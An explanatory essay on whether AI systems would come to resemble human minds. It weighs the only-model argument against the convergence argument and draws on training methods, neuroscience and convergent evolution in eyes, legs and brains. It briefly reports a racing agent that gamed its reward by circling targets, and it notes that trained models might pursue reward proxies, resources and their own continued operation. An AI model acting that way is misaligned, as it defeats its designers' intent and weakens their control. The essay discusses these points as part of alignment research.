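# Would AI systems come to resemble human minds? The only-model argument and the convergent-evolution argument

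## The question and the terms it needs

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems get their abilities from training, and nobody writes their ways of thinking by hand, so it is an open question what sort of mind (if "mind" is the right word) a very capable system would have. It might think much as people do, with human ideas and wants, or it might do a person's work while hardly resembling a person. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping these systems from causing harm, disagree about which to expect, partly because people mean quite different things by "human-like".

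### Training without deliberate design

Programmers once tried to build AI by writing down rules. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, today's general-purpose systems come from deep learning, in which a model learns to do a task from data. The model is a network of simple units that loosely resemble brain cells and are arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. In a network for images, the first layers might learn to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, without a programmer writing a detector for either.

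Engineers choose a network's architecture (how many units it has and how they connect), a body of data, and a training signal, a number that scores the network's outputs. The weights usually start out random. The network produces an output, and the training signal gives the size of the error (the "loss"). A procedure called gradient descent then works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, and adjusts each weight slightly in that direction. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small step size. A training run repeats this an enormous number of times.

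Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would be a disaster, describe AI systems as grown. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that researchers write ordinary, readable code, but say that this code adjusts the numbers, called weights, that make up the AI. Holly Elmore, in *AI is found, not designed*, prefers to call the process a search. There are far too many possible settings of the weights to test each one, so engineers use gradient descent to look for good ones and check the results against human writing, music and images.

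Both words come from people who want to raise the alarm, and they can suggest that engineers have less control than they do. Engineers make many choices and run experiments to learn which ones give better systems. Here, "trained without deliberate design" means only that engineers do not choose the particular features and habits that end up in the weights.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers give the network billions or trillions of examples and train it mostly to predict the next piece of a text. Grammar, facts and the ways people argue all affect which word comes next, so a network that predicts well has to learn a good deal about each. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a network called a base model.

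Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The system tries things, and the training procedure rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, making whatever led to reward more likely. The reward may come from people's judgements of the outputs (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as a program that tests whether code runs or a sum is correct. The source of the reward bears on whether AI systems come to resemble human minds, because people may well prefer answers that sound human, whereas an automatic check gives a human-looking solution and a bizarre one the same score if both are correct.

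The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) discusses the "reward hypothesis", which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, received over time. According to the survey, whether this is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes. Even if it is true, it does not follow that a trained system seeks the reward itself. Someone has to specify the reward, and the training procedure uses it to adjust the system's weights. The finished system may steer toward something else that merely tended to accompany reward during training.

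### One algorithm, many models

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a racing agent whose designers rewarded it for hitting targets. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the lap. Suppose the designers wiped the weights and ran the same learning procedure again, but rewarded the agent only for finishing. If training succeeded, the new agent would head for the finish line. The same learning procedure would have produced two agents that behave differently and, if it makes sense to ascribe goals to them, have different goals.

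The procedure is the *learning algorithm*, and each of the two drivers is a *trained model*, the system that a learning algorithm produces from particular data or rewards. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, complains that people talk past each other by mixing the two up. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, a friendly dispute with another writer on AI and the brain, he considers whether there is only one practical way to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability, or a vast range of ways, with human minds a tiny part of that range. He leans toward the first answer for learning algorithms and the second for trained models, because the same brain-like learner trained with a thousand different reward functions could end up with a thousand wildly different sets of desires. He adds that the thousand resulting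 models might behave alike for a while, since money, allies and staying in operation are useful for almost any goal.

Byrnes thinks that brains work this way too. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, he divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch, which makes up over 90 per cent of its volume, and a smaller, mostly innate part that sends it rewards and other signals. He argues that the human cortex and the squirrel cortex run vaguely similar learning algorithms but receive different rewards. The human brainstem might reward high social status, which leads a person to seek promotion, while the squirrel's might reward burying nuts, which leads it to hide acorns. Byrnes himself calls this an oversimplification. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, a sympathetic essay, describes the wider theory as neuroscientifically respectable but far from validated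 in its details. The distinction between algorithm and model holds even if the theory is wrong, because it also applies to ordinary software. The same learning algorithm can become very good at chess or Go, depending on the reward and the input it gets.

### Four respects in which a system could be human-like

A system could resemble a human mind in its learning algorithm, changing with experience by roughly the procedure a brain uses. It could have human-like concepts, dividing the world into roughly the same things we do, with one pattern of internal activity (a *representation*) for apples, say, and another for promises. It could reason as people do, taking similar steps from question to answer and making mistakes in similar places. And it could have human-like motives, where a *motive* is whatever a system steers toward for its own sake, as distinct from what it knows or can represent.

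An early DeepMind system suggests that an AI can learn partly as the brain does without understanding a task as a person does. The system, presented in 2013, learned to play Atari video games. According to Asterisk, its design borrowed from hippocampal replay, in which the brain rehearses past experience, and from a form of learning that tracks the gap between expected and actual reward, much as some dopamine neurons seem to. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Murray Shanahan (2018) describes running the system in his laboratory at Imperial College London. It reached human level or beyond in many games. But in Space Invaders the gunship flickered about uselessly for hours, and he came away thinking that the system had no real understanding of the game as a person has, as a set of objects that move and follow simple rules.

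The qualifier "as far as he could tell" matters because Shanahan was watching a screen, and examining the network might have revealed concepts that the play did not. His verdict also applies only to the deep learning of that period. Still, the case is a good warning against inferring resemblance from a score. The system matched human players at the game, but it could have done so without their concepts or their way of working things out.

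Language models may be the reverse case. Most use the transformer, an architecture that owes little to the brain, but they learn from a huge amount of human writing. It would not be very surprising if they developed human-like concepts through a process that no brain uses.

A mind can also have a concept without the matching motive. Byrnes gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who can correctly answer quiz questions about honour and justice but are not moved by either. He draws on a few people he has known, and he allows that they have some social instincts, though different ones. The example therefore cannot tell us how far concepts and motives might separate in a machine, but it does show that a very able mind can understand what people value without valuing it.

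### The two arguments for resemblance

According to the *only-model argument*, AI systems will resemble human minds because humans are the only example of general intelligence that AI builders have. Human minds therefore supply the design ideas, the training data and the standard for judging success.

The *convergence argument* is that the problems minds solve, like those eyes solve, have few good solutions, so selection pressure pushes minds from many starting points toward the same region of possible designs. Selection pressure is whatever makes some variants persist over others, in evolution or, by analogy, in training. The region is called an attractor, and the starting points are its basin. According to the argument, human minds lie in this region, so AI systems would end up there too.

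The only-model argument and the convergent-evolution argument have similar-sounding conclusions and are easy to confuse. A remark by the novelist Douglas Coupland helps distinguish them. In *What to Think About Machines That Think*, his answer to a question that the website Edge put to scientists, philosophers and artists, Coupland denies that AI could be alien to us. He argues that we made the technology, rather than receiving it from a UFO, so it can only mirror our humanness. He adds that an AI designed by koalas would be koalacentric.

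Both arguments imply that human engineers would build a human-like AI, so imagining koala engineers is a good way to test them. If the only-model argument is right and there is no convergence, the koalas would build a koala-like AI. If the convergence argument is right, a koala-built AI with general intelligence would become more like a human mind, whatever its makers intended and whatever data they trained it on.

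Either argument could hold while the other fails. If many kinds of mind would work equally well, builders who copy humans would still get something human-like, but only because they copied. A system trained on no human text and designed without ideas from neuroscience would still come out human-like if only one kind of mind works.

The koala engineers are hypothetical, and actual AI research mixes the two influences. Byrnes points out that deep learning researchers took adjustable weights and distributed representations from neuroscience, so the success of deep learning is not clear evidence that the brain's way of learning is the natural one. He gives more weight to cases in which AI researchers came up with an idea and only later found that the brain already used it, though he calls the examples controversial.

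The arguments also concern different kinds of resemblance. Human data is most relevant to whether AI systems would share our concepts and reasoning, because writing records those. Borrowing from neuroscience is relevant to whether they would share our learning algorithm, as is the kind of convergence that Byrnes finds plausible. Both arguments are harder to apply to motives, because human builders can write whatever reward function they like, including one unlike our own.

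### Why the answer matters for alignment

*Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. Someone who asks a friend to watch a toddler doesn't need to list every danger, because the friend already understands danger and cares whether the child gets hurt. If AI systems acquired human-like concepts through training, developers could likewise leave much unsaid. If the systems also acquired human-like motives, developers would have less to instil and check, and could use their ordinary sense of how people go wrong to anticipate, to some extent, how the systems might go wrong. If training produced neither by default, developers would have to specify both the concepts and the motives, then find a way to verify that the system had acquired them.

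Byrnes's dispute with Jacob Cannell is about how much work remains. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Cannell expects AGI to arrive by the brain-inspired path that deep learning has followed so far. He proposes to align it by improving on the brain's own mechanisms of empathy, altruism and love, with repeated tests in simulated worlds. Byrnes also wants to understand those mechanisms, but he does not expect them to appear unless developers build them in. He thinks an AGI probably needs something like curiosity to learn at all, but that nothing about general intelligence requires kindness, and no one yet knows how the brain produces it. A developer who wants an AI to make money can already write a reward for a rising bank balance. That would be an innate drive unlike anything in humans or animals, in a learner that might otherwise be very much like a brain.

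A mind could also be human-like without being safe. Coupland writes that we all hope for a relationship like that of Jeeves and Wooster, P. G. Wodehouse's wise valet and the amiable employer he looks after. But Coupland says we should also prepare for Manson and Fromme, the cult leader and his devoted follower, because "they're human, too". The sociopaths in Byrnes's example have human brains and human upbringings, and they know perfectly well what other people mean by right and wrong. If "human-like" is broad enough to include them, a developer would learn very little about whether to trust a system from knowing that it is human-like.

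## The argument that humans are the only available model

The only-model argument has three versions, which rest on different premises. The design version is about where engineers get their ideas. The authorship version starts from the fact that people make AI, and the forecasting version is about how to predict a kind of system that nobody has built yet. An objection that refutes one version may not refute the others.

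### The design version

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, trained as a neuroscientist. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, make the case for learning from the brain, and they begin with how hard it is to find a working design at all. Written as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. The space of possible designs for a human-level general AI is vast, and working designs are probably very sparse in it.
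2. The human brain is the only existing proof that such an intelligence is possible.
3. So builders should study the brain and borrow from it.
4. So what they build will resemble a human mind.

Hassabis and colleagues argue for the first three steps but not the fourth, which the only-model argument also needs. They call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", because for an engineer all that matters is what works. The neuroscientist David Marr held that understanding a complex biological system means understanding its goals, the procedure it uses to reach them, and the physical machinery that runs the procedure. Hassabis and colleagues want to borrow from the brain's goals and procedures and care much less about its machinery. So even a builder who followed their advice exactly would leave out much of the brain.

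The history they tell is a good reason to accept the third step. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts built the first artificial neural networks, which computed logical functions. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex and worked out how those cells filter and pool signals from the eye. Networks for images now process their input in a similar way. Even dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units for each training example, came from thinking about how randomly real neurons fire.

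Reinforcement learning has similar origins. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food and then that a light predicts the tone. It starts responding to the light, even though the light was never paired with food. This effect helped researchers develop temporal-difference learning, in which a system learns from the difference between one prediction and the next instead of waiting for the reward. Let V(s) be the reward the system predicts from situation s onward. After it moves to situation s′ and receives reward r, it changes V(s) in proportion to r + γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. When the tone follows the light, r is zero, but V(tone) is already high, so V(light) rises. Later programs that played backgammon and Go at expert level used methods from this family.

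Most of these ideas, though, came from animals. Hubel and Wiesel recorded brain activity in cats, and conditioning experiments mostly use animals such as rats and pigeons. Replay, the rehearsal of past experience that DeepMind copied for its Atari system, also came from animal research. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017) describes how certain cells fire in sequence as a rat runs through a maze, then fire in the same sequence while it rests. Engineers therefore have plenty of examples of brains that learn. Most of what they have borrowed is found in both human and rat brains, so a system built from it could be called rat-like about as reasonably as human-like.

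The copying may also have been shallow. Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, point out that when AI researchers turned to neural networks in the 1980s, they passed over the cognitive neuroscience of the day and used simplified neurons based on a 1943 model. They also see no convincing evidence that brains learn by backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent in such networks, although they cite work suggesting that one kind of brain-like process may approximate it. Engineers did take ideas from brain science, as Hassabis and colleagues describe, but the resemblance that resulted is slight.

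### Birds, aeroplanes and the bitter lesson

Flight is the usual comparison. For most of history, flying animals were the only proof that something heavier than air could stay up under its own power, so people who wanted to fly watched birds closely. Otto Lilienthal, the German glider pioneer, wrote a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. Wilbur Wright saw buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and he and his brother Orville built a wing that twisted.

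Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, though. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust, while engineers used a fixed wing for lift and a propeller for thrust. They kept the curved wing because it lifts well in air, and someone who had never seen a bird might have discovered it by experiment. If anything, that supports the convergence argument.

Working designs for intelligence might be rarer than working designs for flight. If they are as sparse as Hassabis and colleagues suppose, builders who depart from the brain's design will find nothing that works and have to return to it. But sparseness is a premise of their argument, qualified with "likely", and one working example cannot show how many others exist or how similar they are to each other. The brain proves that a solution exists, and it may well determine where builders start looking. After that, they will follow whatever improves their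 systems' scores, which may lead them to designs very different from the brain.

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their systems. This helps for a while, but general methods that can use more computation eventually overtake it. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had been trying to capture how people understand the game.

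The early history of AI mostly supports his view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon titled a 1961 report *GPS, A program that simulates human thought*, and a later project, CYC, aimed to replicate human common sense. Dietrich and colleagues describe the early 1960s as a time when academics accepted no examples of thought except human ones, which is roughly the premise of the only-model argument. They also count GPS and CYC among the grand projects whose perceived failures pushed researchers toward new architectures, including neural networks.

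Still, the bitter lesson is mainly an argument against copying how people believe they think, and much less clearly one against copying brains. Sutton recommends two general methods, search and learning, and brains certainly learn. He grants that modern vision networks keep the idea of convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image. Hassabis and colleagues trace the workings of such networks back to the visual cortex. So engineers kept an idea that came from research on cats' brains, even though they discarded much of the human expertise about seeing.

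The argument also doesn't establish which features of the human mind matter, and one example isn't enough to identify them. Newell and Simon saw human thought as the manipulation of symbols, while the network researchers saw it as many simple units working in parallel. People who study the brain disagree in a similar way. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* describes one camp, whose prominent members include the psychologist Steven Pinker, that sees the brain as a collection of innate, special-purpose algorithms for language, physics, social life and so on. Cannell is in the opposite camp and thinks that one powerful learning algorithm acquires all of these within a lifetime. Engineers who followed these two views would build very different systems, and both groups could claim to have copied the human brain.

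Some AI builders may not want to copy the human mind. Dietrich and colleagues think AI should make up for human weaknesses and work alongside people. "Humans are not in short supply", they write, so it is hard to see the point of making more. The design version of the only-model argument is decent advice for an engineer who is stuck, but a weak prediction of what the engineer will end up with.

### The authorship version

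Douglas Coupland's argument doesn't depend on anyone's studying the brain:

1. Only humans will have created the first AI.
2. Whatever humans create expresses their humanness.
3. So AI can only mirror humanness, and cannot be alien to us.

He supports the second premise with examples. Radio, he writes in his Edge essay, gave us Hitler and the Beach Boys, and barbed wire and air conditioning gave us western North America. He thinks people learn what they are like partly by seeing how they use the things they make. He suspects that those who worry about alien intelligence are really anxious about the "unpretty parts" of humanity that AI will reveal.

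To "mirror" humanity can mean to reveal something about the makers or to work the way they do. Coupland's examples support the first meaning, but a conclusion about alien minds needs the second. Barbed wire, for instance, reveals a lot about the people who fenced the plains but does not resemble them. Coupland also writes that AI will mirror us "in whatever manner". That wording is so broad that it also applies to a coal mine, and if the claim would be true however AI turned out, it cannot help anyone predict what AI will be like.

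The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because people set up an AI system's training but don't write its weights. Dog breeders similarly made the greyhound by choosing which dogs would have puppies, and this didn't make the greyhound's mind more human. If nobody designs an AI system's mind, its builders' idea of a mind may never shape it.

Coupland is more convincing about interfaces. He expects people to mould AI software to their own needs and data, giving it a human-centred front end. A chatbot that answers in English and apologises for its mistakes has one, but that doesn't imply a human-like mind behind it. He also mentions in passing how much data a new AI will have to work with, from somebody's grade six report card to the whole of Google Books. This point is a better reason to expect resemblance than the argument it accompanies.

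### The forecasting version

Jacob Steinhardt (2022), a machine learning researcher, wanted to predict AI systems that keep acquiring abilities nobody designed. In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, he recommends comparing future systems with several "anchors", or classes of more familiar things. One is the AI systems of the time, another is humans, and the third is an ideal optimiser, an imaginary system that always finds the best way to meet its objective.

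A forecaster using the human anchor lists things that people do well and current systems do badly, then expects future systems to do them. Steinhardt's list included mastering external tools, learning a new subject from one reading of a textbook, and pursuing plans over months. He was wary of the method because reasoning about AI as if it were a person is very persuasive but, in his judgement, has a mixed record at best.

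A commenter under the post thought the wariness was the real mistake, and called the fear of anthropomorphising AI a traditional blind spot. The comment contains a fairly complete argument:

1. The best guide to an unfamiliar thing is the class of known things to which it belongs.
2. A general AI is by definition a system that thinks, and the class of things that think contains humans and almost nothing else.
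3. People who expected AI to be human-like have predicted its development better than people who did not.
4. So advanced AI will probably be human-like.

Steinhardt replied, also in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, that he did not much like humans as a reference class because the class has "a single data point". Complex systems, which include ecosystems and economies as well as brains, have many more. He added that intuitions about people already affect how we think about any intelligent agent. He guessed that we give these intuitions too much weight by default and have to make ourselves consider other comparisons.

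A single example can't show how much the members of a class vary. The usual estimate of variance adds up the members' squared distances from their average and divides by n − 1, where n is the number of members sampled. With one member, that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Humans show that a mind like ours can exist, but they give a forecaster no estimate of how far other minds might differ from it. Counting the billions of humans separately hardly helps, because they share a recent ancestry and the same basic brain structure.

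A strong track record could make up for the small sample. The commenter credits the human-like view with three successful predictions: that brain-inspired methods (deep learning) would work, that AI would need a long education as people do, and that AI would share more of our cognitive limitations than others expected. This record would be stronger evidence if someone had written down the rival predictions beforehand and scored them all, including the misses. The success of deep learning also partly repeats the design version of the argument, since researchers had built in the brain-like features. And a language model's education is unusually long in that it involves more text than a person could read in many lifetimes.

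Another commenter gave an example where the comparison with humans fails. An attacker can alter an image's pixels so slightly that people see no change, yet a network will confidently misclassify it. Defenders of the comparison replied that the networks are far smaller than brains, and one pointed to an experiment in which people did better than chance at classifying noise-like images of the sort that fool networks. This partly answers the objection, but one defender granted that networks are probably less robust than people, though he or she expected the difference to shrink as networks become more like brains.

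The human anchor is more useful for predicting abilities. Language models now run web searches and write and test programs, much as one would have expected from Steinhardt's list. But companies want AI to do the work that people do, so a list of human skills is also a list of what developers are trying to build. Their success doesn't show how the system does the work. For some questions, the ideal optimiser is the better guide. Steinhardt used it, for example, to suggest that a system trained to produce likely text has no built-in reason to be truthful.

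Some people who like the human comparison now apply it selectively. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* suggests that AI will probably become more like us in having goals and solving problems independently, but will lack our prosocial instincts. This seems more sensible than expecting a whole human mind. But a forecaster who expects only some human features needs a reason for choosing those, and the fact that humans and AI both think doesn't provide one.

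### How human structure gets in

Every version of the argument requires something human to end up in the trained model, through the architecture, the training signal or the data.

The architecture of an AI system takes a little from human minds. Hassabis and colleagues connect earlier attention mechanisms in AI to the way primates look at a scene, shifting from one place or object to the next. Attention is also the central mechanism of the transformer, but a transformer compares all the pieces of a text with one another in parallel, so the resemblance is now faint. The training signal can take more from human minds if it comes from people's judgements.

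Training data can support the argument much better than design or authorship can. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a deep neural network built by people at DeepMind, whose co-founder had argued for learning from brains. The design and authorship versions of the argument therefore apply to it just as they apply to a language model. Yet AlphaFold learned from proteins, and it would be very odd to call the result a human-like mind. Dietrich and colleagues have no doubt that it succeeds at its task, but they don't expect it to tell us anything interesting about human cognition. AlphaFold is narrow, and a general intelligence trained only on proteins and physics might turn out human-like, but convergence would then be the explanation.

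A language model learns from sentences that people wrote for other people. People who write about a promise tend to go on to write about whether it was kept and who was angry if it wasn't, so a network that keeps track of promises will predict the next word better. Human structure can therefore get into a system through its data even if none of its builders has an accurate picture of a human mind, which is the best reply to the point that nobody designs the mind.

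In *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, Cannell argues that truly alien minds would need a separate evolutionary history, with their own languages and cultures. Because AI has no such history, he expects it to be "far more human than alien". One critic objected that language expresses thought but is not itself thought. Cannell answered that humans learn through language too, and that a network can work out the thinking behind sentences much as it can work out a three-dimensional scene from flat pictures. The critic still disagreed, on the grounds that most thoughts are never put into words and that somebody who infers physics from images does not become physics by doing so.

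This is a good objection to the idea that a system trained on writing must think as the writers did. It does not refute the more modest claim that writing contains a lot of human structure for a learner to pick up, which is the part of the only-model argument that survives. Experiments can test how much of that structure a language model picks up. The modest claim is closest to Coupland's version, except that the humans who matter are the ones who wrote the training data. If his koala engineers trained a network on everything that people have ever written, it would talk about mortgages and heartbreak. Human engineers who trained the same network on only recordings of koalas would have no reason to expect that.

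## Convergent evolution in animals: eyes, legs and brains

The convergence argument takes its central idea from biology. *Convergent evolution* occurs when similar features evolve independently in lineages whose common ancestor lacked them. Dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, for example, descend from different four-legged land animals, but both evolved bodies shaped rather like a tuna's. Applying this idea to minds requires first knowing how convergence works in animals and how similar the results are.

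### How eyes came to be alike

Convergence starts with a problem that many lineages share. An animal that grazes on the sea floor benefits from knowing roughly where the light is, and a few light-sensitive cells in a cup of dark pigment are enough for that, but hunting requires sharper sight. In *The Evolution of Eyes*, Land (2000) compares eyes by their acceptance angle, the width of the cone of light that each receptor collects. In a simple pigment cup the angle can be as wide as 90 degrees, and the animal cannot make out anything within it. At 5 degrees, roughly the fruit fly's figure, an animal can detect a one-centimetre object from 11 centimetres away, far enough for a slow flier to avoid hitting it. When some animals became predators in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, both they and their prey benefited from sharper sight.

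Physics then limits which lenses work. A ball of uniform jelly makes a poor lens because it bends light too strongly near its edge, which blurs the image. A lens that bends light most at its centre and less toward the edge avoids this blur. It focuses light at about 2.5 times its radius, while a uniform lens needs about 4 times, so measuring this ratio shows which kind an animal has. Land reports that spherical lenses evolved independently in four phyla (the major divisions of the animal kingdom), and that all of them have a ratio of about 2.5. He knows of no eye that still uses a uniform lens to form images.

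There also has to be a path to the solution on which each small change helps, because natural selection doesn't favor changes for their future benefits. Living snails and their relatives illustrate such a path for eyes. A limpet's eye is an open pit, other species have a deeper cup or a pinhole eye, and others have a closed eye with a lens. These animals are not one another's ancestors, but they show that an eye can be useful at each stage.

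Nilsson and Pelger (1994), in *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, calculated how long a flat patch of light-sensitive cells might take to become an eye with a lens. They started with the patch between a transparent layer and a layer of pigment, let it sink into a cup, narrowed the opening and added a lens, keeping only changes that increased the detail the eye could pick up. The whole sequence took 1,829 steps of 1 per cent each. They multiplied a heritability of 0.5 by a weak selection intensity of 0.01 and a variation of 0.01 in each trait, which gives a change of 0.005 per cent per generation. The number of generations n then satisfies 1.00005ⁿ = 1.01¹⁸²⁹, so n is about 364,000. If a small sea animal bred once a year, this would take less than half a million years, which is very little time in the history of life.

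*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work, often called a simulation, is a theoretical model. The model assumes that selection constantly favours more detail, and it starts with working receptors and pigment. It also leaves out the brain, which Land says could be a problem. So the model shows that there was plenty of time for eyes to evolve, but it can't show that every lineage with a light-sensitive patch will end up with a lens. *Nautilus*, a relative of the octopus, has a large eye with muscles to steady it and an adjustable pupil, but after half a billion years it still has a pinhole and no lens. Almost any blob of jelly behind the pupil would improve its sight. Land finds the lack of a lens more mysterious than the origin of good eyes.

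How often eyes evolved depends on what counts as an eye. In 1977 Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr compared the anatomy of eyes across the animal kingdom and concluded that light-sensitive organs had arisen along at least 40 separate lines, and possibly 65 or more. They relied on features that rarely change once a lineage has them, such as whether the receptor cells carry their pigment on tiny finger-like projections or on a modified hair. Most of the 40 are small pits, and Land says that only about a quarter of the lines led to eyes that form an image. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2024), in *Eyes to See, Brains to Think*, says that the camera eye, the kind humans have, evolved independently at least seven times.

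### Camera eyes and compound eyes

A camera eye has a single chamber and one lens shared by all its receptors. A compound eye, like a bee's, has many tiny facets, each of which has its own lens and contributes roughly one dot to the picture. By Conway Morris's count, compound eyes have evolved at least four times, so there are two common designs for an eye.

Compound eyes are not as good as camera eyes at seeing fine detail. Light spreads as it passes through a lens, causing a blur with an angular width of about λ/D, where λ is the wavelength and D is the width of the lens. A bee's facet is 25 thousandths of a millimetre wide, so the blur is a little over one degree, about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. A human pupil in daylight is a hundred times wider, so the blur is a hundred times smaller. To see twice as sharply, a bee would need facets twice as wide and twice as many along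 each row, making the whole eye four times as wide, while a camera eye would only have to double in width. A compound eye as sharp as a human eye in every direction would be 12 metres across. Kuno Kirschfeld, a biologist, took into account that people see sharply only in the centre of their view and reduced the figure to about one metre.

Most insects have kept compound eyes, a design that Land calls seriously flawed, though in sheer numbers it is the most successful type of eye. One would expect them to have switched to single-chambered eyes, since many already have these as larvae. Land's tentative explanation is that an animal halfway between the two designs might see worse than it did before, because a compound eye gives the brain an upright image and a camera eye an inverted one. He isn't wholly convinced, because spiders and scorpions seem to have made that change.

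In the terms of the convergence argument, eyes have more than one attractor, and which one a lineage reaches depends partly on where it began. Conway Morris is confident that any extraterrestrial astronomers would have camera eyes. He may well be right, because astronomers need very sharp sight, but we couldn't safely assume the same of the most common animal on their planet.

Even eyes of the same type are similar only up to a point. The octopus eye and the fish eye, probably the most famous example of convergent evolution, both have the graded lens. But the octopus's receptors face the incoming light, while the fish's face away from it, and the octopus does its first visual processing in the brain's optic lobe, while the fish does it in the retina. The two eyes are nearly the same in the parts constrained by the laws of optics, but not in the wiring behind them.

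### Legs

Legs are a harder case because insects and vertebrates both walk, but their legs are built differently. Their last common ancestor lived in the sea and probably had no legs. An insect has six legs and an external skeleton of stiff tubes with the muscles inside. A vertebrate has at most four legs, with the muscles wrapped around the bones. An insect's leg bends at the flexible membrane between tubes, while a vertebrate's bends where one bone slides against another. Spiders have eight legs and no muscles to straighten some of the joints, so they extend those joints by pumping fluid into the legs.

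The number of legs also does not seem to reflect what works best. Dogs, lizards and frogs have four because they descend from fish with two pairs of fins. The many thousands of four-legged species therefore count as only one origin of four legs. Some of the earliest four-legged animals had eight toes on a foot, and five became the usual number only later.

Running animals differ much less in how they move than in how their legs are built. Reinhard Blickhan and Robert Full compared running animals in 1993 and found that very different bodies bounce in much the same way. A cockroach pushes off with three legs at a time, a trotting dog with two and a person with one, and in each case the body rises and falls as if on a single spring. The mechanics of moving a weight quickly over the ground on springy supports explains this, and it doesn't require bones or a particular number of legs. The claim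 that minds will converge as legs did is therefore weaker than it sounds, because legs converged a good deal more in function than in form.

### The brains of crows, apes and octopuses

Crows count and make tools. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a tube, without being trained to. Onur Güntürkün, a neuroscientist quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), says a bird with a 10-gram brain does "pretty much the same" as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago.

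Researchers long assumed that birds could not be very clever because they lack a neocortex, the six-layered outer sheet of a mammal's brain where much of our reasoning happens. In the 1960s the anatomist Harvey Karten found that an unlayered part of the bird brain, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contains circuits much like those of the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and concluded that the circuits had evolved separately, because the two structures grow from different regions of the *pallium*, the upper part of the forebrain that all vertebrates have.

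*Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña et al., *Science*, February 2025) compared sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice and tracked when and where their neurons form in the embryo. The finished circuits were similar in structure and function, but their neurons formed at different times and in different regions of the brain. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats.

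Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, catalogued the cells of the chicken pallium by the genes each cell was using, and compared them with cells from mice and lizards. They found that similar circuits contained different types of neuron. The differences are mainly in the excitatory neurons, which pass signals on. Inhibitory neurons quieten other cells, and birds have kept most of those found in other vertebrates, according to AlphaGalileo's press release on the research, *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*.

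Birds and mammals converged on a general plan for processing sensory information and on some of the abilities that go with it. They did not converge on layers, on how the embryo builds the circuit or on the main cell types. The plans also differ in places. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* notes that in birds, the neurons that receive sensory input connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements, and that birds use this route more than mammals do.

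This is good evidence for convergence, but specialists disagree on how to interpret it. Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on the studies for *Science*, told Quanta that Puelles had been right, while Güntürkün thought the findings were closer to Karten's ideas. A third study found that mice, chickens and humans share some stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop, so the two lineages inherited at least some of the same genetic material for building them.

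Octopuses are much more distantly related to us than crows are. The last ancestor they share with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Yet octopuses solve puzzles, unscrew jars and carry shells around as shields. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and Quanta describes its cognitive structures as nothing like ours except that both are made of neurons. Tosches thinks there are few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain, but says that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west". The octopus is therefore stronger evidence than the crow that intelligence can evolve more than once, though it gives us less reason to expect the results to be alike.

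### Deep homology and the count of independent origins

Many of these structures evolved separately but depend on genes inherited from a common ancestor, which biologists call *deep homology*. Walter Gehring's group found that Pax6, a gene that organises eye development in vertebrates, has a close counterpart in flies. When the researchers switched on the mouse version of the gene in fly embryos, eyes grew in odd places such as the legs. They were fly eyes, so the gene had started eye development without determining the kind of eye. Gehring concluded that all eyes descend from one simple prototype.

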